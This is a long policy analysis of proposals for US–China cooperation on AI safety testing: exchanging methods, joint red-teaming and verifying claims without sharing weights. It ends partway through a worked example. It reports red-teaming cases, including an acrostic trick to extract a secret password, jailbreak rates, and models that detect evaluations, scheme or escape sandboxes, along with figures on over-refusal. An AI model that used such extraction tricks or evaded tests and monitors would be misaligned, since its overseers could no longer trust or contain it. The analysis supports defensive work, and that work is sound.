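Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for US–China talks on AI by value and feasibility, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six were involved in Track II or AI safety work. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI ranked near the top when Kimmel combined the two ratings. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new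 models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The results can't settle much, because the sample was small and came from Kimmel's network and referrals, and the poll covered topics for dialogue rather than testing methods. Still, respondents who had negotiated with Chinese officials were more pessimistic than those who had met Chinese experts unofficially, which matters here because most proposals for exchanging methods come from think tanks.

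Sheehan has since given more specific examples. At a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he mentioned tests for loss of control, tests of models that behave differently once they recognise an evaluation, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run models. These are good first subjects because they fall mostly on the safer side of Guest and Williams' division, and because, after the escapes of summer 2026, laboratories in both countries clearly have a use for sandboxes that reliably contain models.

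### Who would take part

The usual cautionary example is the official talks in Geneva in 2024, where the American government sent technical experts but China sent foreign policy officials who were more interested in chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want technical specialists from government agencies on both sides to meet often, with enough senior officials present to give the meetings authority. Knight and Singer would involve people outside government, such as researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. They also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each country separately when US–China relations are bad.

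Singer wants the US government to work closely with American frontier developers, who know their products best and can spot when an innocent-sounding answer would reveal a trade secret. He also thinks officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. Xiao is more worried about individual researchers, who may fear that a frank technical discussion will make it harder to travel later. Meeting online or in third countries might help.

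These writers say much less about who would run the tests in each country. Knight and Singer described an American system in which companies test first, independent evaluators can test as well, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation draws on their findings. They said that China lacks comparable technical infrastructure. Sheehan and the two Brookings authors leave the choice of testers to each country. None of these writers proposes requiring a country to use the methods it receives, so an exchange could go as planned without changing any tests.

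Under these proposals, neither country would get special access to the other's models. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access off the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that the company had withheld from the public after the model found previously unknown weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to exclude export controls and any attempt to make China give up open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer reject a bargain in which China promises more safety in return for chips. Sheehan argues that a government that does safety work only as a concession will do it badly.

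### Method exchange as a first step

Some supporters see the exchange of methods as the beginning of something larger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the two countries to discuss how to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), proposed five deliverables:

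- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
- A definition of the "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps to slow development.
- A regular working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing and restrictions to pace development.
- A joint declaration that research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on controlling them should be public.
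- A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles the first of these, and their new dialogue could host the working group. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentioned neither a definition of a security threat nor a commitment to publish research.

The part that concerns testing is the working group, which would bring together officials, scientists, companies and non-governmental safety groups. One of its tasks would be to find out what the Chinese side means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Although this task is only to clarify a phrase, it is the closest that any of these proposals comes to joint testing. The Center for American Progress added that Washington would want to coordinate with its allies before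 seriously considering any joint mechanism. It did not specify which models the two sides might test, or what access the testers would have.

Under the proposal about research, one country could share methods without any agreement. According to the Center for American Progress, it might be worth publishing American work on alignment and control even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. Americans would benefit too, since many people outside China use Chinese open-weight models. But publishing an exact test, unlike exchanging it privately, would let any developer who reads it train a model to pass it.

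MacCarthy (2026) described a different long-term goal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published on the same day as the Brookings commentary. A neutral technical body would set standards for cyber abilities, bioweapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against them and certify those that passed. American websites and cloud companies might have to check that a foreign open-weight model was certified before hosting it. The official dialogue could take the first steps towards this system by sharing information about risks and ways of assessing them.

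Yet in the Brookings commentary, he and Schonander wanted any forum that grows out of the dialogue to stay "rigidly non-regulatory" and advised the two sides not to aim even for shared norms. The two positions are compatible if another body writes the standards. But a Chinese official who read both articles might reasonably suspect that exchanging methods would lead to a test that Chinese models must pass to reach American customers, and might therefore share less.

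### One biology test, step by step

Knight and Singer give the best starting point for seeing what an exchange would involve, because they discuss a specific biology test, the "wet-lab proxy study". In this test, people do real laboratory work with an AI model's help, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. None of the proposals follows a test all the way through, so the details below are an illustration. Suppose an American institute has designed such a study to find out whether a model helps people with little training do the kind of work needed to grow a virus, and a Chinese institute wants to run a similar study on Chinese models.

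Before anything leaves the United States, officials and developers would go through the material to remove trade secrets and security information, as Singer recommends.

The American institute could then share a general threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. The institute might say that the study concerns someone with a basic biology education, ordinary equipment and no access to an expert, but it would not name the pathogens that worry it most. It would also have to be careful about what it emphasizes, because Guest and Williams warned that if participants dwell on one route to catastrophe, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that those participants have seen their own models make progress along it.

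The institute could also share most of the task design. It would explain that it divides volunteers at random into two groups, gives one group the model and the other only the internet, and compares their work. Knight and Singer include laboratory security and the use of harmless substitutes among the topics to discuss. But if the Americans explained exactly why one harmless procedure is a good substitute, they might reveal which step in making a real pathogen is hardest, so they would probably have to share only a list of routine techniques.

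The scoring rules are the easiest part to share and may be the most useful. They include what counts as success, how long the volunteers have, whether the judges know who used the model, and how many volunteers the study needs. Studies often get the number of volunteers wrong. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it. The institute needs about 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, it would usually miss the effect and might wrongly report that the model was safe. A warning about sample size could greatly improve a Chinese study without teaching anyone any biology.

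The Americans would not share their elicitation methods or the raw questions used in any written test that accompanied the laboratory work. Leaked questions could help an attacker. They could also end up in training data, and later models would then score well by remembering the answers. The Chinese institute would have to write its own questions and develop its own elicitation methods.

Each country would probably keep its test results private as well. Knight and Singer want the two countries to concentrate on how they look for risks, not on the specifics of what they find. Sheehan wants each side to know about the other's safety practices, but he did not ask for an exchange of scores. Guest and Williams pointed out that sharing a method can reveal how capable a country's models are, because some methods are useful only for models above a certain level of ability. A cautious institute would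 therefore wait to share such a method until models of that level were on public sale, so its counterpart would tend to receive the newest methods late.

The exchange would improve the Chinese institute's study, but the two countries' results still wouldn't be comparable. If the Americans found that their model doubled the success rate and the Chinese found that theirs had no effect, the Chinese model might be safer, or the Chinese institute might have been worse at elicitation. To find out which, both institutes would have to run their studies on the same model. That would be a form of joint testing, which these proposals are designed to avoid. So the secrecy that makes the exchange acceptable also prevents it from producing the comparable results that the Venice signatories wanted.

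### The lack of evidence about the other side's models

One objection to parallel testing is that it gives neither country any evidence about the other's models. A Chinese or American institute could receive a method and never use it, or use it and hide an alarming result.

Sheehan replies that the talks don't depend on trust. They are meant to build confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't take their word for it, but he thinks dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has put real thought and effort into the problem. This is plausible, because someone who has never run a laboratory study would struggle to explain how many volunteers dropped out or what the team did when the model refused to help.

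The reply addresses concerns about incompetence much better than concerns about dishonesty. Skilled testers who found something dangerous and hid it would still come across well in such a meeting. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action on it, and would combine what Americans learn in the talks with an analysis of China's interests. That would help Washington predict Chinese behaviour, but it can't establish whether a particular model is safe.

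A second answer is that a country can benefit from its rival's tests without seeing the results. If a Chinese developer uses an American method to find and fix a dangerous flaw, Americans are safer even if they never hear about it. The Center for American Progress uses this reasoning to argue for one-sided publication. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du similarly argue that the United States can gain from safety cooperation without trusting China or sharing frontier models with it, though they are mainly concerned with containing cyber incidents. The answer is sound for developers who release dangerous models because they don't know how to test them, but some may know how and release them anyway.

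MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and restrictions on release might eventually enter the dialogue, once regular contact has restored a minimum of trust. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), cites Cold War cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. Those measures let each side check what the other had, so the precedent supports a more demanding kind of cooperation than an exchange of red-teaming methods.

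The objection currently applies unequally to the two countries, because American testers can download many Chinese models and test them without an exchange with China. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safeguards produced harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. Chinese testers can't download closed American models, so parallel testing leaves Beijing with less information than Washington.

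That American advantage may not last. According to MacCarthy, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. If it does, American testers will lose the ability to test those models independently, and exchanging methods will not restore it.

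## Proposals to red-team models together

If American and Chinese testers probed the same model together, their results would be comparable, and neither side would have to rely on the other's account of the test. Few people have proposed this. Daniel Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made the clearest proposal in China Daily in November 2025. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) contains the fullest analysis of the risks. Another version would leave the testing to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested each other's models, but both companies are American.

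### Castro's proposal

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, separated AI failures that stay inside one country from those that spread. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen, the damage is local and China can deal with it under its own rules. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers every country. Castro also made a commercial argument, rare in this debate, that other countries might respond to a serious failure by imposing overlapping test requirements, which would slow down both American and Chinese companies.

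Castro wants scientific cooperation between US and Chinese researchers rather than shared rules. It would start with a shared record of incidents and weaknesses. Another step would be joint red-team exercises, controlled tests in which researchers look for ways to misuse advanced models. Universities or multilateral bodies could provide the framework, with strict protection for intellectual property. The researchers could also study how to stop people from modifying a model to get round its safeguards, how to identify leaked models, and how to check the security of systems that host models.

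Castro spends only two sentences on the joint exercises and leaves most of the practical questions open. He names misuse as the danger but does not say which models would be tested, or whether testing would happen before or after release. The testers would be "researchers", who could work for universities, governments or companies. He does not say what access they would have, but he probably expected more than the public interface, since testing through that alone would hardly need strict intellectual property protections. He also does not say who would receive the results or what a developer would have to do about a bad one.

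Some of this depends on whether the framework is academic or multilateral. American and Chinese academics already have experience working together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has remained so since. But academics seldom get more access to closed models than customers do, so an academic exercise would mostly cover open-weight models and finished products. Government institutes can get more access. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. But a multilateral framework would need the political agreement that Castro hopes to do without.

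Castro compares his proposal to work in which American and Soviet scientists shared ways to secure nuclear material and prevent reactor accidents. He concludes that "none of this work requires trust or political alignment". His claim is plausible for a record of incidents but not for red-teaming. A successful red team finds a way to get dangerous help from a model, and the developer has to trust the team not to use it or pass it to a government. Nuclear scientists took a smaller risk when they gave each other advice on reactor safety.

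Bucknall and colleagues mention a closer precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visiting scientists came to measure only the size of the explosion, but it is much harder to limit in advance what a red team will learn.

These sources may seem to show more support for joint red-teaming than they do. Castro's article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but it is an American's opinion, not Chinese policy. In its own summary, ITIF wrote of "joint research, incident reporting, and red-team testing", which leaves unclear whether the testing would also be joint. A scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has suggested that the two countries hold scenario exercises on AI risks, jointly or in parallel, but participants in such exercises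 usually act out a crisis to practise their response and don't need to probe a model. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said in October 2026 that the best near-term outcome might be something "short of cooperation".

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together without hurting themselves. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Carnegie's Scott Singer and two people from the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings. None listed a Chinese affiliation, so the paper mainly reflects Western concerns.

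The paper uses "coordination" for work that parties do separately towards a common goal and "collaboration" for work they do together. Parallel testing is mostly coordination, while a joint red-team exercise is collaboration. The paper's example of collaboration is a joint test by the American and British institutes, whose countries are close allies.

They then consider four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets, including ones unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

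The authors apply these risks to four areas of work. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about a system. Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means the software and computers that researchers use, and evaluation covers test methods and the tests themselves. Their assessment runs roughly as follows:

| Risk | Verification research | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluation |
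|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI capabilities everywhere | Low if the method only confirms known facts | Low, because protocols record existing knowledge | Some, because general tools have many uses | Low, though developers may chase scores |
| Helping a rival catch up | Some, if a check reveals unknown properties | Minimal | Some, but partners can watch a shared system | Serious for elicitation techniques |
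| Exposing secrets | Some, especially about hardware and data centres | Little, if partners avoid sensitive topics | Some, if partners build on national systems | Serious for cyberattacks, low for biased content |
| Enabling sabotage | Backdoors in the checking method | No direct route, though states may bend standards | Tampering and misuse of computing power | Little for shared datasets, more for joint exercises |

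Bucknall and colleagues concluded that cooperation is easier on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, but added that rivals should not avoid the two harder areas for that reason. They ranked the areas by risk and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the least risky areas may not be the most useful. A country could reasonably accept more risk for a joint test that uncovered a serious danger than for a shared glossary.

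The low rating for evaluation in the first row may be too optimistic. It is based on the reasoning that a test measures a system without improving it. But developers also train models on tasks that software can score automatically, and a realistic hacking test with an automatic score is such a task.

Their example of elicitation shows how sharing test methods can help a rival. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, and some developers later built it into their products. A tester who shares a better technique of this kind also helps the other side improve its model.

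### Why a joint exercise is riskier than a shared method

According to the paper, the opportunity for sabotage depends largely on how the two countries cooperate. Writing a set of test questions together carries little risk. In a joint testing exercise, the partners may need privileged access to the model and to the systems that run the test, and a hostile partner could compromise either.

If an American developer hosted a joint hacking test, it would provide a model with relaxed safeguards and a simulated company network, and Chinese testers would bring their own software. The developer would have to worry that the software contained a backdoor, and that the testers would study how it contains the model and remember every prompt that worked. The developer, in turn, could record everything the testers typed and learn their elicitation methods and which attacks they consider realistic. Exchanging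 only a description of the test would avoid most of these problems for both sides.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals can avoid exposing secrets by choosing a less sensitive subject, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help Castro much, since his reason for wanting joint exercises is weapons and cyberattacks, the subjects governments most want to keep to themselves. If the two countries ran only the safest tests, they would learn little about these shared dangers.

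Some of the authors' other suggestions offer a partial way round this. They think it would be less risky for rivals to evaluate the systems that monitor and control a model than to evaluate the model itself. A joint team might, for example, check whether a monitor detects a model attempting a forbidden action. Testers could use open software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, both of which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used in a pilot test. They could run it on a computing cluster jointly owned by several countries. Early experiments suggest that a secure environment can keep test data private.

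Joint red-teaming of an open-weight model would remove most of the need for privileged access, so it might be a good place to start. But the two sides would mostly be testing Chinese models, and the Chinese government would have reason to object.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

The best evidence on how rivals test each other comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran safety tests on each other's models in summer 2025 and then published the results. Each company chose and ran its own tests, so the testing was reciprocal, although OpenAI (2025) called it a "joint evaluation". Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes it more accurately as "simultaneous alignment assessments".

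OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI used the public API, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that the companies "briefly opened up their closely guarded AI models", which makes the access sound greater than it was.

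In one of its tests, OpenAI put a password in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by requesting an acrostic poem that would spell out the password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on that set. In another case, Opus 4's response identified the trick and explained that the model should not reply, but the explanation included the password.

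The Claude models were also good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's trained safeguards. In one jailbreak test, the difference from o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In other tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to pursue a goal of its own.

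Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* differed slightly, describing o4-mini as in line with Anthropic's own models and reporting concerns about misuse only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both summaries may be fair, since they could reflect different tests, but a government that relied on only one might draw the wrong conclusion about o4-mini.

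OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as an exact comparison. In the test of conflicting instructions, human red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others. OpenAI had developed the prompt set to find weaknesses in its own models, so Claude's good results may partly mean that nobody had looked as hard for Claude's weaknesses. If an American institute replayed its usual attacks on a Chinese model, it could overestimate the model's safety for the same reason.

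The exercise also covered only part of what Castro wants. The two companies mainly studied how the models tend to behave, and OpenAI said it had not done full threat modelling or estimated how likely real-world harm was. A good result would therefore not show that a model is unable to help with a cyberattack.

OpenAI learned something from Anthropic's tests, some of which covered situations it had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. But the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so the main benefit to OpenAI was outside confirmation. Such confirmation would be worth more to the American and Chinese governments, because neither has much faith in what the other's companies publish about themselves.

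### The agreement that the companies did not sign

In 2026, the two companies came close to doing this again under a formal contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests for weaknesses and dangers. Each would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data from the tests.

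The Chinese headline suggests that the talks were still going on. Citing a summary of the coverage, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggested several obstacles. A tester would learn the weaknesses of a rival's model, which a company would normally protect as a trade secret, and could also distil the model. A company that released a model after a written warning from a rival would be in a much worse position if someone later sued. Nobody has confirmed that any of these obstacles ended the talks. The first two carry less weight under the reported terms, because any paying customer could already question these models. The liability argument is stronger, because a customer's questions would not amount to a formal warning from an expert competitor.

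Elon Musk, whose company xAI also makes frontier models, has proposed going further. He wants leading developers to give competitors a week or two of access to a model before release, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The companies would also hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. The government would act only if a company reported a problem that the developer was not fixing. This would be a big change because members of the Frontier Model Forum, through which several American developers share information about threats, do not give each other unreleased models.

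Cooperation between competitors also carries legal risk in the United States. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. An agreement to test models is different from an agreement to delay them, but the difference would shrink if the companies agreed to hold back any model that failed the tests. An OpenAI executive said the company needed no antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

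### The idea that laboratories should "police themselves"

Washington has reportedly considered giving companies a role in its dealings with China. The Reuters story about laboratories that "police themselves", in the version published by The Jerusalem Post, mentions only sharing information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, not testing. Laboratories could do this by watching for criminals among their own users and warning each other about them, without letting anyone examine their models.

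Musk's plan, which he had described six weeks earlier, also relies on companies to supervise each other. But there is no evidence that Washington had his plan in mind, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's account does not mention Chinese companies taking part. The plan's details therefore may not apply to the idea Reuters described. Reuters relied on one source, who was speaking about an agenda that could still change. Trump and Xi went on to announce the incident channel instead.

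American officials had other concerns that would have made even an exchange of information difficult. The same source said that they were worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and that they wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models. Any Chinese laboratory that joined would have had to cooperate with people who were accusing its industry of theft.

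Kimmel finds another reason for caution in a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi that their governments would not steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel argues that the promise failed because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise by laboratories to police themselves would have a similar weakness unless it specified something outsiders could check, such as how quickly a laboratory must pass on a warning.

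### Testing between companies in rival countries

The basic design of the 2025 exercise could work between an American and a Chinese company. Each would use its own methods to test models the other already sells, through the public interface, so neither would have to hand over weights or unreleased models. Both would publish on the same day so that neither could adjust its results to the other's. Some testers already evaluate the other country's models without an agreement, but an agreement would let them ask the developer to switch off its filters and would give the developer a chance to correct mistakes before publication.

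The legal protections would be much harder to reproduce. If OpenAI kept Anthropic's data in breach of a contract, Anthropic could sue in an American court, which could order OpenAI to produce its records. An American company would have much less chance of finding out what a laboratory in Beijing had kept, and vice versa. The promise not to keep data would therefore depend mostly on trust, during a dispute over copying.

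Joint US–China testing would also lack Musk's backstop, the possibility that a US company that ignored a competitor's warning would have to answer to the government. No authority oversees both American and Chinese companies. If a Chinese tester reported that an American model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the tester could appeal only to the US government, which might suspect that the Chinese government wanted to delay a rival's product.

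Governments can also prevent companies from taking part. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them, and that OpenAI restricted its newest model to customers approved by the administration. Washington soon loosened the restrictions on one of Anthropic's models, but only for a small group that defends computer networks and runs infrastructure. While rules like these are in force, an American company could not let a Chinese laboratory test its strongest models, even if both wanted to.

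The companies may not want to red-team models together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing together with tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Those controls would affect Chinese developers most. Some of them also have little testing experience to offer. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

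In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could treat each other's reports as lists of things to fix, but a company that agreed to a cross-border test would have to expect that the other country might use any weakness it found, even one reported honestly, as a reason to shut the product out. When China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Alibaba banned its employees from using the model, according to Tsinghua CISS. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. The agreement could reduce the risk by giving the developer time to fix a flaw before the testers told anyone else, as security researchers often do with ordinary software. The testers' government would have to accept the delay, and it might not want to if the flaw affected computers in its hospitals or banks.

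## Proposals to check safety claims without handing over the model

In verification, each country proves particular facts about its own tests without giving the other its model weights. Some researchers hope this will let countries check each other's results, which they cannot do if they only exchange test methods. They also hope it will avoid the risk of joint red-teaming, which teaches each country how to misuse the other's model. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the United States and China in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors come from China, the United States and Europe. Two of them had also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, who considered verification research one of the easier areas for rivals to share.

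Shih and colleagues argue that the United States and China could cooperate on more cross-border risks if each had better grounds for believing that the other was keeping its commitments. They caution that the methods they discuss "vary in maturity", and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. The paper therefore continues the work that the IDAIS signatories asked for in Venice, and does not present a system ready for use. It discusses ways to check claims about tests, which is different from joint testing. For example, an American institute could prove its results to China without Chinese testers choosing any of the questions.

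### Turning a goal into a claim that someone can check

Shih and colleagues examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. Suppose the goal is that no company should release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. An inspector can't check that directly, because it doesn't specify a model, a kind of help or a way of measuring it. A checkable version might read: "The model that this company sells as version 5 solved no more than 20 of these 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and this set of tools."

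Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives a similar example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It suggests checking that the model running on a given set of chips is a specific model that has passed certain tests.

Each step from the goal to the claim leaves something out. The goal covers every model and every kind of attack on a hospital, including attacks nobody has thought of, while the claim covers 200 tasks. Negotiators would have to decide which omissions they can accept, and might find this harder than the cryptography. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear arms control and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

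### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify a claim, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, uses a similar division. It lists human audits, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, and hardware that reports what a developer has done. It also includes legal protection for whistleblowers.

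**Oversight** depends on people, such as auditors who interview staff and read internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish. It recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They can discover things that nobody thought to ask about. But auditors remember what they see, and neither government would want the other's auditors to learn a developer's secrets. If each country used its own auditors, the other would have to decide whether to believe them.

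**Proof** relies on mathematics. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data and produces a result that the other can verify without seeing the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on a proof of this kind, called a zkSNARK. A provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic is mainly concerned with customers, who can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model, but it also mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

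Proofs of this kind appeal to rivals because the checker can verify them on its own computer without trusting the developer's chips or employees. They keep the model secret, but the developer must see the test questions to run the model on them, so a government would hesitate to use its best biology questions.

**Infrastructure** means equipment and buildings that both sides can trust to do what they agreed. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer. The developer and the tester agree on a program, the chip runs it on the model and the questions, and each side learns only the final result. The board warned that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. This is a serious limitation here because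 both parties are states and one of them would probably have physical control of the chips.

Each of these approaches can cover gaps in the others. A proof can establish which model produced an answer, which an auditor could hardly do by interviewing engineers. An auditor might find a second model that the proof doesn't cover, and a secure facility can keep the test questions from the developer.

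### Dong Ting's proposal

Dong proposed several of the same tools three months before the Safe AI Forum's paper appeared. Dong thinks the two countries should start cooperating before they rebuild trust, not after, as many people think, because Cold War arms control relied on monitoring and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other. Under Dong's proposal, testers would measure a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, and deceive or manipulate people before its release. Dong also suggests several kinds of evidence that would let outsiders check developers' claims.

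Third parties would run tests that others can replicate. This would partly answer Dong's complaint that American institutions write most of the standards, since a Chinese team could repeat an American test to check the result. But test questions are more likely to leak when more teams have them. Teams could write new questions to the same specification, though they would need evidence that the new set was as hard as the old one.

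Developers would also keep tamper-evident logs of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. In the usual design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. This can expose changes to existing entries, but not an embarrassing test that the developer left out or a false entry it made at the start. The log is therefore more useful if the equipment writes it automatically.

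Finally, Dong points to cryptography that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights or data. Mathematical proof can also sometimes show whether code written by a model does what it should. This is valuable for software security, but a proof about one piece of code is little evidence of what the model might write next.

Dong acknowledges that people will still argue about where to place the red lines and where the test data came from. Models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong says verification has to be continuous instead of ending in a single certificate. Dong also wants it to be independent and "jointly designed", meaning the two sides would agree on how to test and monitor the most capable systems. Dong does not ask for either country's testers to receive the other's models.

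### A data centre that both sides have checked

Dong does not say where the tests would run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a "mutually verified data center" that runs privacy-preserving computations. The other half of the scheme is special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, which would show whether the computing there follows agreed rules.

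Harack and colleagues mostly discuss agreements to regulate AI development and use, which are much broader than checking test results. They conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about data-centre computing but could probably do so within a few years with serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that an agreement might have to cover secret work by militaries and intelligence agencies. Confirming one company's score on one test is a smaller task, so a facility to do this might be possible sooner.

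Both countries would have to trust the building, the machines and the software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Harack and colleagues list combining transparent infrastructure with secret test content as a best practice. Inspectors from both sides could examine the cables and read the code, but neither side would see the other's model or questions.

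The chips are the hardest part to trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and that several countries would have to audit the components to be confident that they contained no backdoors. The two sides could buy more chips than they need and let each side pick some at random to take apart, but a modern chip has billions of components, and the inspectors might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

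*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to remove the need for chips that both sides trust. MIRI is a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper's design uses separate systems to control the flow of information from the developer's servers, through network taps, to a closed environment where the auditing takes place. A chip with a backdoor would be much less dangerous in this system because it would have difficulty sending anything out.

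### One test, step by step

Suppose an American developer wants to show a Chinese institute that its new closed model is not especially good at hacking. The institute's test and the model's weights are both secret. The two parties can use a data centre that both governments have inspected. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **The two sides agree on the claim.** The model should solve no more than 20 of 200 hacking tasks. They fix the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools, and both read the software that will run the test.
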